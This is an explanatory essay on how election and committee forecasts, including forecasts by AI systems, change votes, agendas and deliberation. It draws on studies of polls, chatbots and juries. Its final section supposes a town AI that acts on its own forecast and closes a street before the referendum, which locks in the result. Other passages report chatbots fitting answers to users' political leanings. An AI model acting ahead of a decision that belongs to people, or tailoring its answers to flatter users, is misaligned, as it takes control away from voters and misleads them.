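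Bursztyn and colleagues used their estimates to simulate how Swiss referendums would have turned out with different polls. If polls had always shown the average gap, three results would have flipped, two on immigration and one on pensions. If every poll had been 7.65 points closer, four others would have flipped, including votes on the armed forces and corporate taxation.

These simulations may overstate the effect of turnout. In municipalities with 20 points more support for the trailing side, a poll that was 7.65 points closer was associated with about 0.25 points more turnout and about 1.3 points more of the vote for that side. Turnout was a little over 40%, so the extra voters could have raised that side's share by only about 0.4 points, even if they all supported it. The rest of the increase must have another cause. Some supporters of the leading side may have stayed at home or changed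 their minds, or people may follow their party more closely on the kinds of questions that produce close polls. In that last case, publishing a different poll would not have changed those votes.

Other studies disagree about which side turns out more. Bursztyn and colleagues cite survey research by Connors and others, and a South African field experiment by Orkin, in which the leading side turned out more. Writing about 2016, Westwood suggests that the leader's supporters became complacent, but Westwood's game showed no difference between the sides.

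The town's AI could not publish a self-consistent forecast without information about which side would react more strongly. It should lower its 52% forecast for closure if supporters relax and raise it if opponents lose heart. In the table, the same 6-point fall in turnout puts the vote for closure at 49.4% in the first case and 54.6% in the second, so an AI that adjusts in the wrong direction could predict the wrong winner.

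## Does it matter that the forecaster is an AI?

Most of the evidence on how forecasts affect votes comes from polls and betting odds. An AI's forecast might have more influence than a poll if people think the AI can detect things that pollsters can't, or less if they distrust it. In the most relevant experiments so far, people responded to an AI's prediction, but somewhat less than to a human expert's. A bigger difference may be that an AI can forecast votes that nobody would pay to poll, such as the town's referendum, though these are also the votes it has the least information about.

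### How accurate are AI forecasters?

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best people. In September 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Still, four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

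Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up with them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but it makes a serious argument that an AI anchored to prediction markets will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to the news.

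An AI could do the same with elections by repeating what polls and markets already show. Two weeks before the US midterm elections, Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, asked ten chatbots who would win each chamber of Congress. When he told them to read the polls, the betting markets and his own statistical model first, all ten said that Democrats would win both. Without that material, six of them predicted that Republicans would win the Senate. Democrats won both chambers, so the chatbots' success seems to have depended on other people's forecasts.

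A few days later, the journalist Attkisson (2026) asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to call the closest races. The table compares Grok's forecasts for five Senate seats with the polling averages and results in *How accurately did polling, Polymarket data predict 2026 election results?* (Jaime, 2026). Each figure is the leading party's margin in percentage points.

| Senate race | Grok | Polling average | Result |
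|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Democrat by 2 | Democrat by 2.2 | Democrat by 12.1 |
| Michigan | Democrat by 4 | Democrat by 2.6 | Democrat by 6.8 |
| Ohio | Democrat by 2 | Democrat by 2.4 | Democrat by 4.8 |
| Iowa | Republican by 2 | Republican by 0.1 | Democrat by 4.1 |
| Kansas | Republican by 6 | Democrat by 4.1 | Democrat by 4.8 |

Grok correctly predicted three of these five winners, and the polls had four of them ahead. Grok's margins were off by 6.5 points on average and the polls' by 4.3, although the polling averages probably include later polls. Both underestimated the Democrats in every race. Grok also forecast that the Democrats would win 230 to 235 House seats, while Morris (2026) put the result at 255 to 260 in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*.

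These five races are a thin record, and because one national swing affected all of them, they are closer to one test than to five. Earlier elections add little evidence. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily before the 2024 presidential election. Many models refused to predict the winner, and the winner the researchers inferred from the models' answers about exit polls changed from one question to the next.

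Another method is to have a language model play individual voters, then add up their choices. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) did this for the 2021 Czech parliamentary election, and some models came about as close to the result as the late polls had. But developers trained these models after the election, so the models may have learned the result from their training data. The town's AI could not have learned the result of a vote that is still six weeks away.

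### How many voters ask a chatbot?

Surveys differ widely on how many Americans use AI for election information. Asharq Al-Awsat's *36 % من المشاركين استعانوا بالذكاء الاصطناعي لاختيار مرشحي مجلس الشيوخ* reported that 8% of adults told the Pew Research Center in October 2026 that they had used chatbots for this purpose during that year's campaign. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) cited a September survey by a foundation of political consultants, which found that about one in five voters had done so. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) cited a third survey, which found that two in five Americans had at some point looked for election information with AI tools.

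UK AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* estimated that 13% of eligible voters in Britain used chatbots to inform their choice around the 2024 general election. Part of the gap between this estimate and the share of people who have ever used an AI tool probably comes from the questions, since ever having used an AI tool is a broader category than having used a chatbot during one campaign.

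These figures cover all kinds of election information, so fewer people will have asked who was going to win. But when the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions, some of those questions were about projected winners, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

Yale researchers observed about 2,500 regular chatbot users in the weeks before the midterms, and 36% asked a chatbot for help choosing a Senate candidate. When users had shared their political views and asked for a recommendation, ChatGPT named a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

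A Princeton audit described in CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) seems to contradict this. Voters in five states sent scripted questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, and before the election ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers. But the audit used single questions that mentioned one priority, while the Yale participants could continue the conversation. Similarly, a chatbot that avoids a single question about who will win might give a forecast later in a conversation, so scripted tests could understate how often voters get one.

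An AI's forecast can have an effect even if few people ask for it, but many must ask before the effect is large enough to matter. Suppose the AI forecasts a 60% chance of closure instead of 50%, and each extra point in the forecast raises support for closure by 0.14 percentage points among those who hear it, as in the experiment with random poll figures. If 8% of the town's 600 voters hear the forecast, closure gains less than one vote. If 40% hear it, closure gains about three.

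### What people do when an AI has predicted their choice

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied how people act when they think an AI has already predicted their behaviour. They ran four studies with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A held $1. Participants learned that an AI had already predicted their choice. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Their choice could not change the contents.

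Taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking Box B alone. But a participant who believes the AI can predict her choice may reason that if she takes only Box B, the AI will have foreseen this and filled the box.

In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the sure dollar when they thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided what was in Box B. In the second, 42% to 45% gave it up with an AI and 15% with a random generator. Across the two studies, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number of people who gave up the dollar divided by the number who kept it, so the share who gave it up rose by a smaller factor. Chatting first with a bot that asked personal questions made no detectable difference.

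Nobody told participants how accurate the AI was, and it was not predicting anything. On average, they thought it would predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, someone who treats her choice as a clue to the prediction should expect $1.86 if she gives up the dollar and takes only Box B, and $2.14 if she takes both boxes. She should expect more from Box B alone only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

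People who gave up the dollar also rated the AI about as accurate as people who kept it did. Naito and Shirado infer that the two groups differed in whether they saw their own choice as tied to the prediction. Some participants took only Box B for another reason. They guessed that the AI would expect them to play safe, so they did the opposite, though the box would have been empty if they had guessed right.

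The third study used hypothetical everyday situations. In one, a company had already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether she would interview elsewhere. She then had to decide whether to accept another interview. Participants gave up the extra opportunity in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% with a prediction from an AI and 36.6% with one from a human expert. People don't seem to give AI predictions special authority, and some participants objected to being judged by an AI.

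In the fourth study, 201 people played the box game five times and saw the result after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other half it always predicted that they would take both boxes. Its predictions never changed, but its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted to the AI.

Much of this adaptation may be ordinary learning. When the AI always predicted both boxes, Box B was always empty, so people who took it alone got nothing and had good reason to switch. The prediction was an acted-on forecast because it changed the money in the boxes. Ordinary learning explains less about the other group, who could have earned $4 instead of $3 by taking both boxes, yet the share who took only Box B did not fall.

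None of these experiments involved a vote, and no participant's payment depended on what other people chose. The AI also claimed to predict what each participant would do. A forecast that 55% of a town will support closure doesn't predict how any one resident will vote, so a resident can oppose closure without proving the forecast wrong. The experiments are closer to a chatbot telling her that it expects her to vote for closure. Naito and Shirado suggest that AI predictions could also help or harm cooperation by changing what people expect of one another, but they did not test this.

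### What might make an AI's forecast different from a poll?

One model can answer millions of people, so they may all receive the same mistake. Suppose each forecast's error has a standard deviation of three points. If residents consult five independent forecasters and average the forecasts, the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average's error falls to about 1.3 points. If everyone asks one AI, it stays at three points and everyone receives the same error. Using several chatbots might not help much, because Wheeler's ten chatbots gave the same answer after drawing on the same kinds of material.

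With the effect of 0.14, a three-point error would change only two or three of the town's 600 votes. The same error could matter more in a crowded race where supporters are looking for a candidate to unite behind. But people receive a chatbot's answer in private, unlike a front-page poll, so a resident doesn't know whether her neighbours asked the same question or what answer they got.

An AI can also fit its answer to the user, which a published poll can't do. The Princeton researchers found some evidence of this in ChatGPT's answers about candidates and policies. They asked each question both with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and with it off. With memory on, answers leaned slightly more towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations before the election and 0.08 after it, though the second difference could be due to chance. Cen and colleagues also found that telling a model "I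 am a Democrat" could change its answers about the election.

These studies do not show that chatbots also fit their forecasts to users. If they did, supporters of closure might be told 56% for closure and opponents 48%, and residents would discover the difference only by comparing answers. Each side would think it was ahead, and the losers might be more likely to doubt the count. Turnout could also rise on both sides if people vote more when their side is ahead, as they did in some laboratory elections.

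An AI forecaster may also differ in tone. Tim Chambers, who led the tests of seven chatbots, told NPR that they deliver answers in an authoritative and convincing way despite meaningful errors. The tests found outdated or inaccurate information in 13.9% of answers about how to vote, but didn't measure whether a confident tone made voters more likely to believe it. In the Brennan Center's experiment, betting odds changed people's expectations even though few thought the markets were accurate, so a forecast may be able to change expectations without sounding authoritative.

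There is better evidence that AI makes forecasts available where polls are not. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. The forecaster estimates an AI can do a week of human research in half an hour. Rational Ground's *We Built Our Own Election Forecast* (2026) describes asking Claude and ChatGPT every day to write imaginary election-night broadcasts for every major midterm race. If a candidate wins in seven of ten broadcasts, the site counts that as a 70% chance.

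Several voters told NPR that they also used chatbots to research local races that the news barely covered. Those voters have little other information, and in the experiment with random poll figures, undecided people were swayed most. The chatbots' forecasts were also worse when Wheeler took away the polls. An AI's forecast may therefore have the most influence on the votes it is least able to predict. This is an inference from separate studies, but it fits the town's vote well, since no pollster is likely to survey 1,000 people about one street.

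A chatbot can also explain its forecast and answer questions about it. Experiments published in 2025 show that talking to a chatbot can change how people intend to vote. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. About one in ten participants in those two countries changed how they said they would vote, according to AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show*.

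The researchers had told these chatbots to argue for a side, so the results don't measure the effect of a forecast. But the chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and they were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Waldron also describes a related study in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories, even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The content of the chatbots' messages seems to have mattered more than whether people knew an AI wrote them.

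An honest forecast can contain the same sort of material. If a resident asks why closure is likely to win, the AI might list the shops that support it and the accidents it could prevent. Those are reasons to expect a win, but they are also arguments for closure. The explanation could change more votes than the number, even if the AI isn't trying to persuade anyone.

### Can a forecaster gain credibility by changing votes?

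In 1987, Richard Henshel and William Johnston described how a forecaster's influence could grow from one election to the next. People believe a forecast, and some of them move towards the predicted winner, which makes the forecast more accurate. People then trust the forecaster more, so the next forecast changes more votes.

Suppose closure would get 52% without a forecast, but the AI announces 56%. If nobody believes the AI, it misses by 4 points. If each point the forecast is above 50 adds 0.14 points to closure's vote, closure gets 52.8% and the AI misses by 3.2. If the AI's growing reputation raises that effect to 0.5 points in later votes, the same forecast produces a 55% vote and misses by only 1 point. The AI looks more accurate, although it has not become better at judging what people think.

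A bandwagon effect can also make the AI look worse. If the AI announces 52%, which is the share closure would have got anyway, the effect pushes the result above the forecast. The loop therefore helps forecasts of vote share only when they exaggerate the leader's support. When a forecast names only a winner, any shift towards that side makes it more likely to be right. An underdog effect would weaken the loop by making confident forecasts fail more often.

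Naito and Shirado's repeated game offers some evidence that people revise their trust in this way. Average belief in the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58% for all five rounds. But their estimates imply that belief rose by about one point per round among people for whom the AI always predicted both boxes, the group in which its accuracy improved, and fell by about 1.3 points in the other group. These changes are small. The players also saw a result every minute or so, while voters may wait years between elections and forget who predicted what.

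An AI may build a reputation before it forecasts any election. Pollsters become known mainly for forecasting votes, but people can judge an AI by its answers about medicine, its work on their computers or its success in the Metaculus Cup. People in the town already trust their AI because of its traffic lights, so its first referendum forecast could have a great deal of credibility.

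## How do forecasts affect agendas and deliberation?

A forecast can influence a decision before it reaches voters by affecting what goes to a vote and when. If the town's AI forecasts that voters will reject the closure, the council can change the plan, or postpone or cancel the referendum. A forecast can also change what a committee discusses if members hear it while they are still making up their minds.

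### Votes that never take place

In legislatures, party whips serve as human forecasters. They ask colleagues how they will vote on a bill, try to persuade the doubtful ones and report the count to the party's leaders. If the count is too low, the leaders can withdraw the bill.

Minutes before a vote was due in March 2017, Republican leaders in the US House of Representatives withdrew a bill to overhaul the health insurance system set up under Barack Obama, according to PBS. The bill would fail if more than 22 Republicans opposed it, and outside organisations counted as many as 34 opponents, according to The Week's *House pulls health-care bill after failing to get enough Republican votes*. President Trump had demanded a vote that Friday, win or lose, according to Fortune's *House Republicans Pull Health Care Bill Due to Lack of Votes* (2017).

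The forecast of defeat had good evidence behind it, but nobody can know whether it was right. Some of the 34 may have been holding out for concessions and might have given in at the last moment. Other members might have opposed the bill too once defeat looked certain. The House narrowly passed a revised bill that May, but that doesn't tell us whether the original would have failed.

A count near the threshold also changes the bargaining. The leaders could lose only 22 members and had 34 opponents, so they had to win back 12, and each of the 34 could ask for more than if the bill had been safe. A forecast can therefore change what a bill contains as well as whether it comes to a vote.

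A forecaster may get credit for predicting the defeat of a bill that never came to a vote. If a forecasting website had asked whether the House would pass the bill by the end of March, the correct answer would have been no, and anyone who predicted defeat would have scored well. If the prediction made the leaders give up, it was self-fulfilling, even though it changed no member's opinion of the bill.

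Counting only the votes that take place can also hide forecasting errors. Suppose the town's AI assesses 100 proposals and gives each of 40 a 20% chance of passing, so the council drops those 40. If their real chance was 50%, about 20 proposals that would have passed never reach a vote. The AI's record covers only the other 60, and its forecasts for those could be perfectly calibrated. To discover the mistake, the council would have to vote on some proposals that the AI predicts will fail.

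Dropping a doomed proposal can still be sensible, because it saves time and gives supporters a chance to fix what people dislike about it. But a forecast made six weeks before a referendum can't fully allow for what the campaign would have changed, and cancelling the referendum also cancels much of the campaign. Similarly, when a candidate withdraws because of a bad poll, as one in Michigan did after a fabricated poll, voters can't prove the poll wrong.

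### Donors, journalists and officials

A forecast can also change votes by changing how much money a campaign gets. Suppose a bus operator plans to pay for leaflets supporting closure, and the leaflets would persuade 20 of the town's 600 voters. The AI forecasts 45% for closure instead of 50%, and the operator decides the leaflets would be a waste of money. The lower forecast would directly lose closure about 4 votes, at the rate found in the experiment with random poll figures, while the lack of leaflets would lose it 20.

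The 20 is an invented number, but the example shows why such experiments may understate the total effect of a published forecast. In the experiments, no donor sees the figure, no newspaper drops its coverage and no volunteer quits.

*Price as Focal Point* claims that donors, party officials and other elites are far more sensitive to betting odds than voters are, but it does not measure the difference. The claim is plausible, since a donor gains little by backing a loser, and one large donor's decision matters more than one voter's.

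Its main political example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. Before his debate with Donald Trump on 27 June, the Polymarket odds that he would withdraw were reportedly about 19%. They rose to 33% during the debate and to roughly 50% by the next day. Biden withdrew on 21 July.

The betting odds may have helped push Biden out of the race. A donor who saw them could infer that other donors had doubts too, and that it was safe to stop giving or to speak up. But donors had also watched the debate, read the polls and talked to one another, so they might have stopped giving or spoken up without a betting market. To isolate the effect of the odds, researchers would need an event that moved them without otherwise changing Biden's prospects. The paper acknowledges this problem and makes no strong causal claim.

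The paper also proposes an index of how much social force a price move should have. The index multiplies three numbers, which measure whether the move lasts, how one-sided the trading is and how widely the bets are spread among traders. The debate scores about 0.15, compared with about 0.68 for the July attempt to assassinate Trump. If the index is right, the odds were a weak signal after the debate, and Democratic donors and officials were probably reacting to the debate itself.

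However, the scores come from a different contract, on whether Trump would win the election, and they rest partly on rough estimates. Trump's price jumped 11 points after the debate, but four hours later it was up only 2. The odds of Biden withdrawing were still much higher the next day, so the Trump contract is a poor guide to how credible those odds seemed.

Because people get a chatbot's answers in private, its forecasts would probably have less of this effect on donors, unless newspapers began to quote them as they quote betting odds.

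### What an early count does to a discussion

*Inside the Jury* (1983), a study of mock juries by Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington, describes two styles of deliberation. A *verdict-driven* jury votes early, and its members then cite evidence for the verdict they favour. An *evidence-driven* jury puts off voting, tries to work out what happened and then looks for the verdict that fits. Juries that needed only a majority tended to be verdict-driven, while juries that had to be unanimous tended to be evidence-driven.

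A forecast can affect a jury the way an early vote does. If an AI announces that nine of the twelve jurors will vote to convict, the other three hear that they are outnumbered before anyone has discussed the evidence. They may say less, and the majority may see less reason to listen to them. Unlike a ballot, the forecast may also be wrong about what jurors think, and a juror who has no view yet may adopt the one the AI seems to have assigned to her.

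Jurors who already agree may vote early because there is little to discuss, so the jury research doesn't prove that early voting makes discussion worse. Experiments on estimation give clearer evidence because researchers can control what each participant sees.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students sat in groups of 12 and gave five estimates for each question. Between estimates, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and neither for the rest. The researchers paid only for accuracy, so nobody earned anything by conforming.

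When students could see others' estimates, their own moved closer together. They became more confident, even though the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range, so the estimates would have misled anyone relying on the group for advice.

A mathematical identity explains how people can converge without the group improving:

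squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Suppose three councillors estimate how many extra cars per hour a road closure would send down a side street, and the true number is 200. The table shows their estimates before and after they hear the average.

| | Before | After |
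|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 120, 180, 270 | 185, 190, 195 |
| Average | 190 | 190 |
| Average squared error of individuals | 3,900 | 117 |
| Diversity | 3,800 | 17 |
| Squared error of the average | 100 | 100 |

Each councillor's estimate is now closer to the true number, but the average hasn't changed. The range of estimates used to include the true number and no longer does. An outsider who sees three councillors almost agree on 190 would have no reason to plan for 200.

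Seeing other people's estimates doesn't always have this effect. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four sets of experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how people's first estimates are distributed and on how far influence is concentrated in a few sources. If every member consults the same AI, influence is about as concentrated as it can be. Whether that helps would depend on whether the AI moves the group towards the truth.

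### How a forecast can hide what members know

In an *information cascade*, people who choose one after another ignore their own information because the earlier choices seem to outweigh it. Economists worked out the theory in the early 1990s. Suppose nine councillors vote aloud, in turn, on whether closure would make the street safer. Each has researched the question separately and has a 70% chance of being right.

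The first councillor votes according to her research. If the second agrees with her, the third should join them even if his own research points the other way, because two findings outweigh one. The fourth councillor then learns nothing new from his vote, so she and everyone after her should also join them. If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the third councillor is in the same position as the first. Councillors who reason like this reach the wrong answer about 16% of the time. If each voted on their own research, the majority would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

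The council could prevent this cascade by having everyone vote at once, but that would not help if the AI had already announced a forecast of the verdict. Suppose the councillors believe, correctly, that the verdict the AI forecasts is the right answer 80% of the time. Each councillor should then trust the forecast over her own research, which is right only 70% of the time. When all nine do so, the forecast always comes true, but the council is wrong 20% of the time, twice as often as if everyone had ignored the AI. Although the AI was better informed than any one councillor, the votes no longer combine what the nine councillors know.

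In this model, councillors weigh evidence perfectly and consider only their own vote. Real people often put more weight on their own judgement than the model allows. Councillors can also undo the cascade by telling one another what their research found, but a confident forecast may make this seem unnecessary.

### AI in the discussion

Recent experiments with AI in groups have mostly tested facilitators and advisers, though some come close to testing forecasters. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some information that the others lacked, and what each could see pointed to a different candidate. Groups could identify the best one only by combining what they knew.

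In two-thirds of the groups, an AI followed the chat without access to the right answer. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of the groups without an AI.

The AI had to judge where a group was heading before it could suggest an alternative, which is close to forecasting the group's decision. It didn't announce that judgement but used it to keep the discussion open. The experiment can't show how much the judgement contributed, because the AI also summarised and prompted. The groups with an AI were also more likely to end up unanimous, so challenging early agreement need not prevent later agreement. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an earlier experiment with 281 groups, found that AI facilitation led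 people to share more information but did not significantly change their decisions.

Other studies tested what happens when an AI recommends an answer. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people making moral decisions went along with an AI that gave reasons about as often as they went along with a human majority. An AI that gave no reasons had little influence. People who followed the human majority in public often answered differently in private, which suggests they wanted to avoid open disagreement. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* reports that people choosing between diagnoses used advice from both AI and human advisers, but gave more weight to the human advice even when the researchers presented the two as equally valid.

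These results suggest that committee members would feel less pressure to agree with an AI's own opinion than with their colleagues. The effect of a forecast is harder to predict, because a forecast is the AI's claim about what those colleagues think. Members who believe it may feel pressure to agree with a human majority even if no such majority exists, though neither study tested this.

An AI's influence also depends on whether members hear it together. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 18 pairs of people held video discussions with access to an AI that could speak. When the AI joined the call, the pairs evaluated its contributions more critically, but they kept engaging with it out of politeness, which gave it more chances to influence them. When each person could consult it only in a private room, they used it to strengthen their own case and did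 not notice when it persuaded them. A councillor who privately asks an AI whether her motion will pass might also bring the answer back as an argument, and her colleagues could not question the AI themselves.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) showed people AI predictions of support for a policy after they had voted on it. An AI interviewed participants about their lives and opinions, and a model used the interviews to predict how strongly each of them would support proposals such as a higher minimum wage. Participants saw everyone's predicted support on a chart. They could dispute their own position on it and listen to other people explain their experiences.

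Among the 181 participants, those who used the chart trusted the process more and thought it more legitimate, even though every participant faced decisions they had voted against. The predictions can't have influenced votes already cast. The experiment doesn't show whether the predictions themselves helped, because the chart also let people hear one another's stories.

### How markets constrain a central bank

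Central bankers have long worked under public forecasts of their own decisions. Traders bet on what the Federal Open Market Committee will do with US interest rates, and the prices of those bets imply a probability for each outcome. *Price as Focal Point* describes how one inflation report in April 2024 lowered the implied chance of a June rate cut from about 50% to 19.4% in a day.

The Federal Reserve, the committee's central bank, also surveys dealers and investors about their expectations before every meeting. In *Central Banking with Many Voices*, Vissing-Jorgensen (2020) argues that these expectations limit what the committee can do, because members would look inconsistent if they set a rate that differed from what they had led markets to expect, and they dislike doing so. A member who can shift expectations before the meeting therefore gains an advantage in it.

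Members can do this through speeches or by leaking to journalists and market newsletters. Vissing-Jorgensen found discussion of leaks in 114 of the committee's documents from 1948 to 2013. At a June 2012 meeting, Richard Fisher, who led the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, urged his colleagues to keep every option open and "not use the argument that markets expect us to do X or Y".

Vissing-Jorgensen's model has two members who disagree about the right rate. Once either of them has spoken to the public, the committee sets:

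rate = (1 − w) × members' average preference + w × market expectation

Here w measures how much the members mind contradicting the market relative to missing their own preferred rates. The market expectation is traders' estimate of the members' average preferred rate. Suppose one member wants 3%, the other wants 4%, and w is 0.5. If neither speaks, they settle on 3.5%. If only the first speaks, and reveals just enough one-sided information to make markets expect 3%, the committee sets 3.25%.

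The second member has the same incentive to push markets towards 4%. If both speak, their efforts cancel out, so markets expect 3.5% and the committee sets 3.5%. But suppose bad inflation news then leads both members to want a rate half a point higher. Without the earlier publicity they would set 4%, but they now set 3.75% because markets still expect 3.5%.

The two members face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by speaking whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither spoke. In the model, this happens when their disagreement is large compared with the news that might arrive before the meeting, and they know enough confidential facts to mislead the market. If they disagree only slightly, both may stay quiet.

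The Federal Reserve's experience offers some evidence that publicity reduces flexibility. In 1994, it began issuing statements when it changed its target interest rate. It made 62 of 93 changes between scheduled meetings from 1982 to 1993, but only 7 of 62 from 1994 to 2016. Vissing-Jorgensen thinks officials became reluctant to act between meetings because an announcement would limit their options at the next one. Other changes at the Federal Reserve over those decades could also have contributed.

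Competition to shape expectations can also damage the discussion. In December 1989, Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Open Market Committee, warned that members would stop talking about sensitive subjects if someone kept leaking what they said. His predecessor, Paul Volcker, had restricted the policy discussion to committee members after a series of leaks.

Whether an AI's forecast could constrain a committee like this depends on why the committee follows expectations. In Vissing-Jorgensen's model, members are reluctant to contradict the market only if one of them has disclosed something about their preferences, so an outside AI's forecast would do little to constrain them. In an account by the economists Jeremy Stein and Adi Sunderam, the Federal Reserve dislikes upsetting the bond market regardless of where the market's expectations came from. In that case, an AI that traders trusted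 could constrain the committee even if no member had disclosed anything.

If shops have bought delivery bikes because the AI forecast that the town council would approve the closure, councillors who vote against it will have to explain their vote to the shopkeepers, even though no bond market will react to it.

### Why forecasts may matter more in small groups

One person's reaction to a forecast matters more in a committee than in a referendum. If each of the other voters is equally likely to go either way, a member of a nine-person committee has about a 27% chance of casting the deciding vote, compared with about 3.3% for a resident in a referendum with 600 other voters. Turnout usually matters less in a committee because most members attend, but a forecast can reverse a 5-to-4 decision by changing the vote of one member of the majority.

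Committee members may also be easier to influence, at least early on. In the experiment with random poll figures, undecided people responded most, and members of a deliberating body are supposed to stay undecided until they have heard the arguments. But committee members also know more about the question than most voters, which should make them less likely to rely on what others think.

A forecast about nine people is also close to a prediction about each of them, unlike a forecast about a whole town. If the AI forecasts that a committee will split 5 to 4, everyone in the room may be able to work out which member is the predicted fifth vote. Naito and Shirado's box games therefore apply more closely here than they did to a referendum.

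Such a member may feel bound by the prediction. If she has told colleagues that she leans towards closure, and the AI then counts her as a supporter, she will have to explain any change of mind. Or she may resent being taken for granted. If the other eight members are split evenly and she votes against whatever result the AI announces, no announced result can be correct. In the referendum, it took 24 such voters to make a correct forecast impossible.

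A committee member can at least tell her colleagues that she has not decided, and they then learn that the AI's fifth vote was a guess. A voter in a referendum cannot respond this way because the forecast never identifies her.

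## What changes when the AI acts on its forecast before the decision?

An AI can change the result of a vote without telling anyone its forecast, because acting on the forecast beforehand changes what people are voting on. If the town's AI expects closure to win and raises the bollards six weeks before the vote, residents will be deciding whether to reopen a street after living with the closure, rather than whether to close an open one.

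### How a wrong forecast can come true

Suppose only 48% of the town's voters really favour closing the street. We can measure how much each voter wants closure by the hours they would give up to get it, counting hours they would give up to keep the street open as negative. These values are spread evenly from −52 to +48. If the street is still open on polling day and closing it costs nothing, closure loses with 288 of 600 votes.

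Suppose instead that the AI wrongly forecasts 55% for closure and closes the street before the vote. The bus company moves its stops, the council repaints the junctions and shops change their delivery hours. For every resident, the taxes and trouble of undoing all this would be as bad as losing 5 hours. A resident who would have given up 3 hours to keep the street open (a value of −3) now does better by leaving it closed. Everyone with a value above −5 votes for closure, so it gets 318 votes, or 53%.

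Nobody has changed their mind about which kind of street is better. The 30 voters with values between −5 and 0 still wish the AI had not closed the street, but they now have good reason to vote for closure. The average resident loses 2 hours if the street stays closed and 5 if it reopens, but would have lost nothing if the AI had never closed it.

The forecast was wrong when the AI made it but had become correct by the time of the vote. It overestimated support at the time it was made by 7 points, yet missed the final count by only 2. If the AI had forecast a defeat and left the street open, that forecast would also have come true.

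### Why people may vote to keep what they have

Decisions are hard to reverse partly because people adapt to the new arrangement. In *Policy Persistence*, Coate and Morris (1995) argue that something must change once a policy is in place that makes it hard to remove, even after it has outlived its purpose. They object to the usual explanation, that beneficiaries lobby to keep the policy, because a group strong enough to keep it should also have been strong enough to get it introduced.

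In one model, a firm chooses between two lines of business, one of which the policy favours, and pays a cost each time it switches. After the firm switches to the favoured line, the policy's value to it rises by twice the switching cost, because the firm no longer has to pay to benefit from the policy and would have to pay to switch back if the policy ended.

Suppose a bakery in the town earns 100 a year delivering by van on an open street. On a closed street it would earn 80 with vans or 95 with cargo bikes, and changing vehicles costs 8 in either direction. Before the closure, the bakery expects to earn 87 in the first year if the street closes and 100 if it stays open, so it opposes the plan by 13. Once it has bought the bikes, it can earn 95 if the street stays closed, or 92 if the street reopens and it goes back to vans, so it now prefers closure by 3. The total shift is 16, twice the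 cost of changing vehicles.

The bakery will buy the bikes only if it expects the closure to last, because they would add less than 2 to its earnings in six weeks. An interim closure should therefore change fewer votes if people believe it is temporary. If they know that the AI closes streets only when it expects closure to win, they have a reason to invest. However, Coate and Morris's model has no voters. In it, a firm protects the policy by paying a politician. The paper is also theoretical and reports no measurements.

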